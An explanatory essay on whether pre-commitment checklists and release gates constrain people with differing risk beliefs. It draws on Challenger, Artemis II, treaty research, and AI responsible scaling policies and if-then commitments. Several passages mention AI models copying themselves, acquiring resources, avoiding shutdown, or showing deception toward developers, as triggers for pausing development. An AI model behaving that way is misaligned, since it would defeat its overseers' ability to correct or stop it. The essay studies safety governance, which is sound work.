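# Do pre-commitment checklists and release gates constrain people with different beliefs about risk and legitimacy?

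## What is a release gate, and when does it constrain anyone?

A release gate is a point in a process that people may pass only if conditions written down beforehand are met. Rocket launches, surgical operations and drug approvals have them, and companies that build AI models now use them to decide whether to release a model to the public. The gate is often a checklist, a fixed list of items that someone must confirm before an action goes ahead. Both are forms of pre-commitment, a step people take now to narrow what they can, or will want to, choose later. People agree on the test before much is at stake, in the hope that it will settle the decision when the stakes are high.

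That hope is easy to hold among people who already agree. It is less obvious what a gate does when an engineer thinks the machine may well blow up and a manager thinks the engineer is fussing, or when two offices each claim final authority. It helps to define strictly what it means for a test to constrain anyone before asking whether one test can constrain both sides.

### The parts of a gate

On 2 February 2026, NASA rehearsed the countdown for Artemis II, a flight that was to carry four astronauts around the Moon. In such a rehearsal, the launch team fills the rocket with real propellant and runs the clock down without lighting the engines. Hydrogen leaked where the fuel line meets the rocket. Under NASA's limit, reported in Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026), the team was to stop the flow if the leak reached 16%.

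The trigger is the observation that brings a commitment into force, here a leak reading of 16%. The pass criterion is the result, stated in advance, that allows the team to go ahead, here a reading that stays below 16%. The assessor is whoever decides which of the two has happened, here the launch team. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026) records that the team stopped fuelling twice because the leak exceeded allowable limits, then resumed. AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) put the leak during fuelling at 12 to 14%, which the team found acceptable. Then the leak spiked, and NASA ended the countdown with five minutes and 15 seconds left.

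Nobody overrode the limit that day. An override means going ahead despite a "stop" result, with or without a formal waiver. But NASA had amended the limit, which means changing the test itself. *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II*, a news report from the same month, says the agency inherited a 4% limit from the Space Shuttle and raised it to 16% after the first Artemis flight. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that test data supported the change. That may be true, and a limit carried over from another vehicle isn't necessarily right. But a leak of 12 to 14% passes under the new limit and is at least three times the old one, so counting only overrides would miss the decision to raise the limit, which mattered more.

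The Shuttle itself is the better source on overrides. Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had put a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985, after gas damaged a backup O-ring in a nozzle joint. Under the rules, such a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed the constraint, assessed whether it had been met, and had the power to waive it. He waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. A handwritten note on the problem report read "constraint can be lifted by project manager". The officials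 at the top of the launch chain knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

### Three jobs that a checklist can do

When the Presidential Commission asked Mulloy what a constraint meant, he described a duty to present the latest data at the next review and show that the old reasoning still held. He treated a constraint as an item to discuss, while others would read it as a bar to flight, so he would not have said he was breaking a rule. This confusion is common because people use the word "checklist" for tools with quite different purposes.

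One job of a checklist is to keep people from forgetting steps they already want to take, as when a pilot forgets to set the flaps. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes the cockpit checklist as a response to distraction, fatigue, overload and complacency, with a crew member reading the steps from a page instead of relying on memory. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), NASA says the main purpose is to ensure that the crew configures the aircraft properly on every flight. Degani and Wiener's 1990 study for NASA, *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, notes that investigators often name misuse or non-use of the checklist among the causes of accidents.

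Another job is to share information. In the "challenge and response" method that the Flight Safety Foundation's *Checklists* (1991) describes, one pilot calls "Flaps 20", and the other repeats the words and moves the lever, so that both know where the flaps are. The Shuttle's Flight Readiness Review did the same on a much larger scale. Contractors certified their own hardware in writing, and the certificates went up through four levels of management to the head of space flight. For Challenger, everyone followed the procedure, but no certificate mentioned the O-rings. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected had he known how many of the manufacturer's engineers opposed the launch. The Commission thought a launch "highly unlikely" if the people deciding had known all the facts, and on that reading they needed information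 rather than restraint.

Another job is to stop someone who wants to go ahead. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) prohibits launching through precipitation, when peak winds exceed 29 to 39 knots (depending on height above the ground), or within 30 minutes of lightning near the flight path unless certain other measurements meet set requirements. A launch director may have forgotten nothing, know everything the team knows, and still want to launch through rain. If the rule prevents the launch, it has constrained the director. A rule constrains people when it makes them act differently from how they would have acted on their own judgement, whereas reminders and information help them do what they would choose anyway once they had the facts. People are also more likely to argue with a prohibition than with a reminder, which gives a rough way to tell them apart.

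### What people disagree about

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, discussed the launch with NASA in a long teleconference. They recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The discussion is unusually well documented and involved several different arguments.

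People at NASA disagreed about how likely they were to lose a Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one vehicle.

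They also disagreed about what the evidence showed, as people can even when they start from the same estimate. The flight at 53°F had left thick black soot beyond the first seal, which suggested that cold weather was a danger. But a flight at 75°F had let soot through as well, and several people on the line concluded that temperature did not explain the damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, answered that the cold flight had been much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't. Officials also took the record of safe landings as proof that the joint could survive some erosion, but Feynman took the erosion as a warning, because the designers had never meant the seals to erode.

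A third dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, which no amount of data can settle. Almost a year earlier, after the 53°F flight, Thiokol had told NASA that the next flight might show the same damage and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". Someone could agree with that prediction and still refuse to fly, because calling the damage acceptable is a judgement about what a crew's lives and a delayed schedule are worth.

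Finally, people may dispute legitimacy, or who has the right to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had wanted an engineering decision rather than a management one. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol executive asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his recommendation. Boisjoly, who had lost the argument about the seals, thought the new recommendation was wrong but did not contest management's authority to make it. He told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

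Mulloy objected that no launch criterion for joint temperature existed and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. His objection was reasonable in principle, because pre-commitment should prevent people from writing tests the night before, whether the new test would stop a launch or allow it. But the existing criteria had a gap, and following the principle meant leaving it open. Lund later recalled that Thiokol normally had to show that the booster was ready, but that evening felt obliged to show that it would fail. A list of reasons to stop lets people go ahead in any case its writers did not foresee, whereas a requirement to prove safety holds them back in the same case.

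### A rule for wanting to go

Suppose that an actor weighs a launch in the simplest way. Let *B* be the benefit of going, *L* the loss if disaster strikes, and *p* the chance of disaster that the actor believes in. The actor goes ahead when

*p* × *L* < *B*

With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the cut-off is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. (This counts the benefit even if disaster follows. If only a safe flight earns it, the cut-off is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.99%, and both decisions below stay the same.) An optimist who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% expects a loss of 1 against a gain of 10 and wants to go. A pessimist who puts it at 5% expects a loss of 50 and does not. Neither need be reckless or timid, since they place the same values on the outcomes and disagree only about *p*.

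People who disagree about probabilities start with different values of *p*, while people who disagree about evidence differ on how far an observation should change *p*. Disputes over acceptable risk concern *L* and *B*. Two people might agree that *p* is 0.5% and *B* is 10, but disagree about the size of the loss. One puts it at 1,000, expects to lose 5, and goes ahead. The other puts it at 10,000, expects to lose 50, and stays on the ground. More testing would not resolve their disagreement. The formula also leaves out who has the right to decide, and therefore whose *p*, *L* and *B* count, so people can agree on every number and still fight over the decision.

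### The one cell that matters

Now add a gate. The actor either wants to go or wants to stop, and the test comes out one way or the other.

| | Test result: go | Test result: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Actor wants to go | The actor goes, with or without a gate | The gate restrains the actor, provided the actor obeys it |
| Actor wants to stop | The actor stops; a pass is permission, not an order | The actor stops, with or without a gate |

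Artemis II ended up in the top left. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) reported that managers had declared the mission "go" and that only weather might still delay it. Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026) confirms that the rocket flew on 1 April. The gate did not change that decision, though the work of preparing to pass it may have changed a good deal beforehand. NASA's weather rules allow for the bottom left, because they let the launch director hold the rocket for a hazard that the list does not cover. A gate can therefore stop an optimist from going ahead, but a pass gives a pessimist no reason to go ahead except what the test has taught them.

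The gate restrains someone only in the top-right cell, and even there it may fail. The optimist expects to give up 9 by obeying (a benefit of 10 less an expected loss of 1), so an override or a convenient amendment will look attractive. Mulloy's launch constraint was in that cell for half a year and stopped no flight. Amending the rule can have the same effect less visibly. Feynman described how NASA certified turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two samples had run without failure. When cracks appeared, NASA dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. It also redefined failure as a blade breaking right through rather than cracking, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

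A recorded "no-go" therefore proves little by itself. The log entry is the same for an optimist whom the test held back and a pessimist who would have stayed on the ground anyway. The February rehearsal is at best suggestive evidence that a gate restrained anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that controllers had wanted to run the clock down to half a minute, but they may not have wanted to continue with hydrogen leaking from the fuel line. A sensible team with no written limit might well have stopped at the same reading.

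Political scientists have met the same difficulty with treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but they may sign only those that require what they already meant to do. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reasoned that if a treaty constrains, a state that signed would have complied less had it not signed, other things being equal. She studied a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. In yearly records from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions about 26% of the time and non-signatories about 76%. But among states that later signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. She concluded that the promise had little effect beyond that of the conditions that had led states to make it.

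*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply published the same month, disputed her statistical method and argued that a commitment can both screen who joins and constrain them afterwards, which applies equally to gates. If careful people are the first to sign up, the commitment may still constrain them later, but their good behaviour can't show whether it did. We may be able to learn more from a launch, because people often record what they want before the result is known, in schedules, minutes, or a recommendation to launch that someone then has to withdraw.

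## Why would people who disagree about a danger sign the same checklist?

Optimists do sign release gates, sometimes alongside people who think the optimists are reckless. By the arithmetic so far, they have no reason to, because a gate can only block something they think is worth having. They sign partly because someone who doubts that a condition will ever arise expects to give up little by making a promise that depends on it. Negotiators use this to close deals between people who cannot agree on a forecast.

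### A bet in place of an argument

Suppose a builder insists that he can finish an extension in two months, and the customer doubts it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, recommends a contingent contract, which has terms like "if this happens, we do that". The customer offers a 5% bonus if the builder finishes on time and charges a 5% penalty if he is late. If the builder believes his own estimate, he expects the bonus, while the customer expects the discount, so they can agree to the deal without either persuading the other.

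A release gate can work in the same way. For example, a clause might require work to stop if a certain trigger occurs. Signing is worth 10 to each side whatever happens later, perhaps because it ends a quarrel or pleases a regulator. The optimist values a stop at -100, and the pessimist values it at 200. The optimist thinks the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring, while the pessimist thinks the chance is 60%.

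| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of signing | +10 | +10 |
| Value of a stop, if it comes | −100 | +200 |
| Chance of the trigger | 5% | 60% |
| Expected value of the clause | −5 | +120 |
| Total | +5 | +130 |

Both sign. Had the pessimist asked for an immediate stop, the optimist would have lost 100 to gain 10 and refused.

Put generally, the optimist signs when

*q* × *C* < *S*

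where *q* is the chance of the trigger, *C* the cost of stopping and *S* the benefit of signing. With these numbers the cut-off is a 10% chance. The deal therefore depends on the disagreement, and persuasion can wreck it. If the pessimist talks the optimist up from 5% to 15%, the clause costs 15 against a benefit of 10 and the optimist walks away, unless the same argument has also made stopping look more worthwhile.

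*q* is the chance that the trigger is met, while *p* in the launch example is the chance of disaster. Someone could give the trigger a 60% chance, as the pessimist does, but think that nothing bad would follow from it. This person would expect to lose 60 from the clause and wouldn't sign for a benefit of 10. A contingent contract brings together people who disagree about what they will observe, but it does much less for people who expect to observe the same thing and disagree about what it would mean. An AI developer who expects its next model to be very good at biology, but thinks the talk of bioweapons is overblown, is in the second group.

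The bet also assumes that neither side knows much more than the other. The Program on Negotiation reports a warning from Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor, that a sceptical homeowner may simply be misinformed and end up overpaying through the bonus. The terms people offer can also reveal what they know. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to put a lot of time into a set of designs and offered her a royalty. The company should have been persuading her that the sets would sell, but its offer suggested that it feared they wouldn't. With a release gate, the developer usually knows far more about the product than the other parties do, so it may readily accept a trigger only because its engineers have already run the test and know the result.

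### Agreeing on the rule without agreeing on the reason

People who want different things need another kind of deal, because their disagreement isn't about a forecast. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described one that courts use constantly. Judges who disagree about justice still have to decide cases together, so they make "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle on a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on a deeper theory. People may support protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, for the sake of stable ecosystems, or in the hope of new medicines. They may agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without having much of a theory of punishment.

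Much of a good checklist consists of specific rules, like speed limits, that people can accept for different reasons. One member of a launch team might accept a hydrogen limit to protect the crew and another to protect the launch pad. But Sunstein also described agreements in which people settle on a general principle and leave the cases open. For example, legislators agree that a regulation should provide "a margin of safety", and others then have to work out what that means. People who disagree can sign either kind of agreement, but more will probably sign the vague kind because it settles less. A gate that requires "adequate safeguards" leaves the dispute to whoever decides what is adequate, so signatories who also disagree about who should decide have agreed on very little.

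The precise sort also has a weakness, because people who accept a rule for different reasons can lose those reasons at different times. Someone who wanted to save a plant for its medicine may lose interest once a laboratory can synthesise the drug. Similarly, a company that accepted a gate to satisfy a regulator may see no point in it after the regulator has moved on, while an employee who accepted it for fear of an accident still wants it.

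### How the argument reached AI

In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI developers adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In such a policy, a developer states which abilities its current safeguards can handle and at what point it would have to stop deploying or improving its models until the safeguards caught up. METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it intended the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, development would stop where dangerous abilities appeared and continue where the worries proved overblown.

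METR gave the example of a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. A developer might promise to test for this ability and, if it appeared before security was strong enough, to keep the model in extremely secure settings or pause further development.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and credited its name to an earlier paper. In his main example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in weapons. If a model's advice could give this person a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists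 are highly unlikely to be able to steal the model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

Karnofsky called this "an appealing compromise" between people who expected the ability imminently and people who expected it very late or never. The first group would expect important safeguards soon, while the second would expect to do little beyond running some tests. He added that the parties need not agree on whether the danger was near, only that certain situations would call for certain safeguards. That still requires substantial agreement, because someone who expects the ability but isn't worried about it would not accept that it calls for safeguards.

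He also offered reasons for a developer to sign that had nothing to do with stopping, which help account for the 10 in the example. The promise would give test designers a clear target, and the company would know which safeguards it needed and by when. The idea spread quickly in 2024. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that a group of prominent researchers calling for "evidence-based" regulation had proposed much the same plan, matching possible future conditions to responses.

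### A to-do list and a postponed quarrel

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than its compliance with its own safety procedures. It dropped this commitment in 2026. When Anthropic made the commitment, critics said it was hardly a pause, which to them meant that the company wanted to continue and couldn't. The conditions then in force for continuing to train models were mostly security measures that Anthropic already knew how to carry out, so it could complete them and continue.

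Defenders replied that the measures had to be in place before a sufficiently capable model existed, so training would have to wait if the security work ran late. They were right that a deadline can constrain a company even when every task is feasible. But a company that sets both its security budget and its training schedule can usually plan them so that the security requirements never delay training.

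Karnofsky would have said that a large part of the point of such a promise is to make a company prepare early enough that it never has to stop. He quoted Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams had had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time. If Anthropic would not otherwise have hired those people, the promise constrained it, even though there will be no "stop" on record. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account of itself, and a company expecting to sell its models to banks and governments might have wanted better security anyway.

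Other critics objected to the bargain itself, because a promise about later lets everyone sign without settling what to do now. METR edited its post in October 2023 after readers worried that it would seem to endorse conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve an immediate one globally and reliably. Similar objections followed when *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) suggested a treaty between states that would let national AI safety institutes determine when AI had come too close to escaping control. One reader complained that this was not a solution if the institutes still had to work out the crucial details. Another, replying to the same proposal under the title *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there.

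The worked example gives a rough idea of when a pessimist should hold out instead of signing. Suppose that signing rules out an immediate stop. The clause is worth 130 to the pessimist and an immediate stop is worth 200, so holding out makes sense only if the campaign for an immediate stop has more than a 65% chance of succeeding. Few people campaigning against a large industry would claim that. But the 130 assumes that the optimist will really stop. If the pessimist thinks there is only a half chance of that, the clause is worth 70 and the cut-off falls to 35%. With no trust at all, it falls to 5%. The case for signing depends much more on what the other side will do than on how either side rates the danger.

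### What would change their minds

The if-then argument is partly a bargain and partly a hope that the evidence in the "if" will bring the two sides closer together when it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, examined this directly in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers ask people who disagree to work together to find out why. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes 22 participants in two camps. The concerned camp was made up of experts in the field, and the sceptical camp was mainly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both camps read background material, argued online and on calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

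The median concerned participant moved from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.1% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Dylan Matthews, who covered the study for Vox, concluded that ignorance of the other side's case could not explain the gap, because if it did, weeks of exposure to that case would have moved people more.

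The participants also looked for "cruxes", observations they could make by 2030 that would shift their forecasts the most. For each one, they estimated the chance of catastrophe if the event happened and if it did not. An important crux for both camps was whether METR or a similar group would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR proposed a similar trigger a few months later, so the two camps could at least agree on what to check. But they did not expect the result to bring them much closer to agreement. By the participants' own numbers, one of the best cruxes in the study would close about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

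According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the two camps differed mainly over the long-term future and over who bore the burden of proof. A contingent contract would have suited them well if they had differed mainly over the next few years, because a bet on those years would have settled a good part of the argument. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar dispute over the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch, when they felt obliged to show that the booster would fail.

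One result is more favourable to the bargain. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours singled this out as the study's surprising result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Part of the disagreement seems to be about timing, which a conditional promise handles well, though the wider definition of harm makes the two sets of figures hard to compare.

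The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they do not represent everyone who might sign a release gate, and none of them was running a company. The peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025, *Risk Analysis*), has a subtitle about the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report used the phrase "potential and pitfalls".

### The price of a signature

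The optimist in the worked example signed at an expected cost of 5. If the trigger occurs, the optimist owes 100 and has already collected the 10 for signing. The decision to sign is therefore almost no evidence that the optimist would be willing to pay the 100.

The terms are a little better for a signer who plans to break the promise. Suppose breaking it would mean a loss of 30 from embarrassment. A signer who plans to carry on regardless expects to lose 5% of 30, or 1.5, for a net gain of 8.5, while one who plans to stop expects a net gain of 5. Von Stein's signatories to the Monetary Fund's rules had at least mostly changed their behavior before they joined. A promise about an event that nobody has yet seen doesn't require any such change, so it does little to screen out signers who plan to break it, and little to constrain them later.

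The builder's customer can enforce an agreement more easily, because the customer holds the money and can pay 5% less. A company that promises to stop its own work has to enforce the promise against itself, and Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally. The people who proposed these policies knew about this weakness. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Karnofsky wrote that they should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Both saw the commitments as practice for regulation. Both also suggested escape clauses for a developer whose less careful rivals were pressing ahead. These clauses are understandable, but they further reduce the expected loss from signing. If the optimist thinks the escape clause will apply half the time, that loss falls from 5 to 2.5.

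A penalty for failing to stop would help, and the best time to ask for one is at the start. If the penalty is 150, an optimist who means to stop will never pay it, so the expected cost of signing is still 5. An optimist who had meant to cheat would now rather stop, which costs 100. If a developer claims to think the trigger very unlikely but refuses any penalty, the other side has some reason to suspect bad faith. The refusal isn't proof, since an honest developer may fear that a hostile assessor will announce the trigger when it has not occurred.

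An optimist who signs a checklist thinks the trigger is unlikely. If it happens anyway, the signer will be surprised, and can conclude either that the danger is real or that the trigger was badly chosen. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise that people might have made in 2020, but didn't, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause. But a developer who would gladly have signed that promise in 2020 could now sincerely reply that such behaviour has turned out to be less alarming than it sounded.

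## Why would anyone keep to a checklist they have come to think is wrong?

An optimist who takes the trigger as proof of danger will stop readily. The hard case is the optimist who still thinks the danger is small, blames the test for the trigger, and would give up 100 by stopping. Legal philosophers have debated this kind of case for decades, mostly with judges and drivers in mind, and some think it has no fully satisfactory solution.

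### A good rule that gives a bad answer

Rules are general, so they get some cases wrong. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. But officials who judged each driver individually would make mistakes too. Schauer compares a procedure expected to make six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one expected to make ten. Choosing the first is sensible, even though someone can point to each of its six mistakes and complain that the right answer was obvious.

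The trouble for the person who has to follow the rule builds up in steps:

1. A fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but people who judge case by case will go wrong more often.
2. So it is rational to adopt the rule, and to leave out any exception for cases where it seems wrong, because people would misuse the exception.
3. A case arrives in which the actor weighs everything, including the damage that a breach would do to the rule, and judges it better to break the rule.
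4. A rational person does what seems best, all things considered.
5. So the actor would be irrational, by their own lights, to obey a rule that they were rational to adopt.

Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, named the problem for the gap between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. He and another legal scholar, Emily Sherwin, later expanded the paper into a book, *The Rule of Rules*. Alces (2003) explained in a review, *The Unruliness of Rules*, that they think a community needs rules to settle its moral disagreements, and that rules can do this only by replacing the reasons behind them. But people still have those reasons, and will sometimes be right about them.

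Alexander pointed out that a rule would be worth almost nothing if it let people break it whenever they had better reason, on balance, to do so, since everyone would simply do what they thought best. A hydrogen limit with the words "unless the team considers it safe to continue" would have the same defect. Schauer described a firmer rule, which people may break only if their reasons are strong enough. That narrows the gap, but people must still obey when their case for breaking the rule is good but falls just short of the required strength.

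Schauer responded by accepting that two people can both be right and still be opposed. Suppose it is irrational for a launch director to obey a limit against her best judgement. The designer of the launch rules may still expect that when directors disagree with the rules, the directors will usually be wrong. The designer is then right to stop her from doing what she is right to attempt. Schauer called this the "asymmetry of authority". In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he accordingly defended rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers.

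This works less well when the designer and the director are the same person. Schauer thought rules have little or no role where a single decision-maker both makes and applies them. Mulloy was close to being in that situation, since he imposed, assessed and waived the Shuttle's launch constraint. Any organisation that writes a gate for itself is close to it too.

### Can anyone mean to keep such a promise?

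Someone who expects to think a checklist is wrong when the time comes to follow it may be unable even to intend to follow it. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will reach your account in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

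In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. By then the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You can see this tonight, so you know that you won't drink, and it is hard to intend something you know you won't do. Kavka concluded that our reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

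Kavka had found the same difficulty in conditional intentions, which are closer to a release gate. Much of the benefit of promising to stop comes from other people believing the promise, while the drawbacks come from stopping. A signer who expects to find the trigger convincing can sincerely intend to stop, but one who expects to dismiss it is in the position of the toxin drinker, except that regulators and the public cannot scan the signer's brain for the intention and will reward the signature alone. It may also be common for people who think a trigger very unlikely to sign in good faith without imagining the day it occurs, and so without finding out whether they would keep their word.

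### Arguments for obeying anyway

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a binding rule gives people a reason to act and also a reason to disregard certain other reasons. For example, someone who has to decide on an investment late at night, and knows she is too tired to judge it, may sensibly refuse to consider its merits. Her refusal is still reasonable if the investment turns out to have been a good one.

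Schauer gave two grounds for this sort of deference and attributed both to Raz. Someone else may be better at working out what ought to be done, or the decision may not be mine to make. Boisjoly relied on the second ground when he accepted that Thiokol's managers had the right to decide, even though he thought they were wrong about the O-rings. But an optimist who thinks that alarmists wrote the test has no reason to trust their judgement, and someone who thinks they had no right to write it won't accept that the decision was theirs. Raz held that an authority is legitimate mainly when people would act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. Under his theory, doubters who are right about the test need not obey it, while those who are wrong ought to obey it but won't know that they should.

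Another reply is to judge the whole plan instead of its last step. David Gauthier, in work that includes *Assure and Threaten* (1994), argued that a million dollars and a day of pain is better than no money and no pain, so it is rational to plan to drink the toxin and then to drink it. His broader argument, as Darwall (2022) explained it, was that people who always do what benefits them most at the moment tend to do worse by their own standards, because others will often make a profitable agreement only with someone who will keep it. Edward McClennen, whose *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) examined Gauthier's argument, defended a similar capacity to carry out earlier plans, which he called resolute choice.

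Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objected that intending to drink the toxin is rational only because the billionaire pays for the intention. Nobody pays for the drinking, so the good reason for intending does not become a good reason for drinking. Once the money has arrived, a person who drinks suffers a day of pain and gains nothing.

Even if Gauthier was right about the toxin, his argument gives the optimist little reason to stop. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier held that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. The toxin drinker ends up far better off, but the optimist who stops has gained 10 and lost 100, and would have been 90 better off never signing. A defender could reply that the optimist should judge the promise as it looked on the day of signing, when it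 was worth 5 on average, and that someone who honours many such bets will come out ahead. That reply is fair for an insurer but less persuasive to an organisation that may face only one such stop in its history.

Resolute choice also requires that whoever keeps to the plan is the one who made it. A new chief executive or a newly elected government may inherit a gate they always opposed, in which case they have no earlier plan of their own to carry out.

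The philosopher Michael Bratman made a more modest proposal, which Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, considered the most promising of its kind. Because people have limited time to think, it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, as long as they have sensible habits about when to reconsider. This describes a pilot with a cockpit checklist quite well. But someone who stands to lose 100 will almost certainly reconsider, and Sherwin noted that once people do so and conclude that they should break the rule, following it is no longer rational on Bratman's theory.

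Sherwin also doubted that people are always entitled to look away from the evidence. She cited the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who doubted his ship was safe, talked himself out of his doubts, and sent it to sea with passengers aboard. The ship sank. Clifford blamed the shipowner for stifling his doubts. If that was wrong, it may also be wrong to stifle evidence that a rule has misfired. But the comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to override a gate, because the shipowner also wanted to go ahead.

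### Tying hands

Franck, in a reply to Alexander, suspected that the gap is a starker problem in theory than in practice. He may be right, partly because people seldom rely on reasoning alone to keep a promise. Kavka had to rule out several remedies to make his puzzle work. You could otherwise promise someone who would never release you from your word, sign a contract that gave all your money to your least favourite political party if you didn't drink the toxin, or hire a hitman. Any of these would give you a reason to drink it tomorrow, which would let you intend tonight to do so.

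In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster took his model of precommitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. This removes an option and also hands control to people who can't hear the song because they have wax in their ears. An army that burns the bridge behind it removes the option of retreat without anyone else's help, but then it can't retreat even when it should.

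The economist Thomas Schelling described a gentler device in the 1980s. Patients at a cocaine clinic in Denver could write a letter that would ruin them, such as a doctor's confession to the state medical board, and leave it with the clinic. They took drug tests at random times, and the clinic posted the letter if a test found cocaine. Patients could still take the drug, but they risked much worse consequences, and somebody else assessed the result and imposed the penalty. Schelling had earlier noted, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that negotiators can bind themselves by declaring a position so publicly that abandoning it would humiliate them.

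Elster later became more sceptical about how often people impose such devices on themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. This motive makes the devices less noble but no less effective.

### What a breach has to cost

Apart from removing the option altogether, these devices change what an actor expects to pay for an override. Let *G* be the gain the actor expects from going ahead, *d* the chance of detection, *F* the sanction, *R* the lost reputation, and *A* the weight the actor gives to the authority of the rule. The actor keeps to the test when

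*G* < *d* × *F* + *R* + *A*

For the optimist whose trigger has occurred, going ahead is worth 100. Suppose that the chance of detection is 0.5, the sanction is 80, the lost reputation is 30, and the optimist gives the rule's authority no weight. The right-hand side comes to 40 + 30 + 0, or 70, so the optimist overrides. A moderate change in any one of the numbers reverses this:

| Single change | Gain from overriding | Expected cost | Decision |
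|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | Override |
| Detection rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 100 | 102 | Stop |
| Sanction rises from 80 to 150 | 100 | 105 | Stop |
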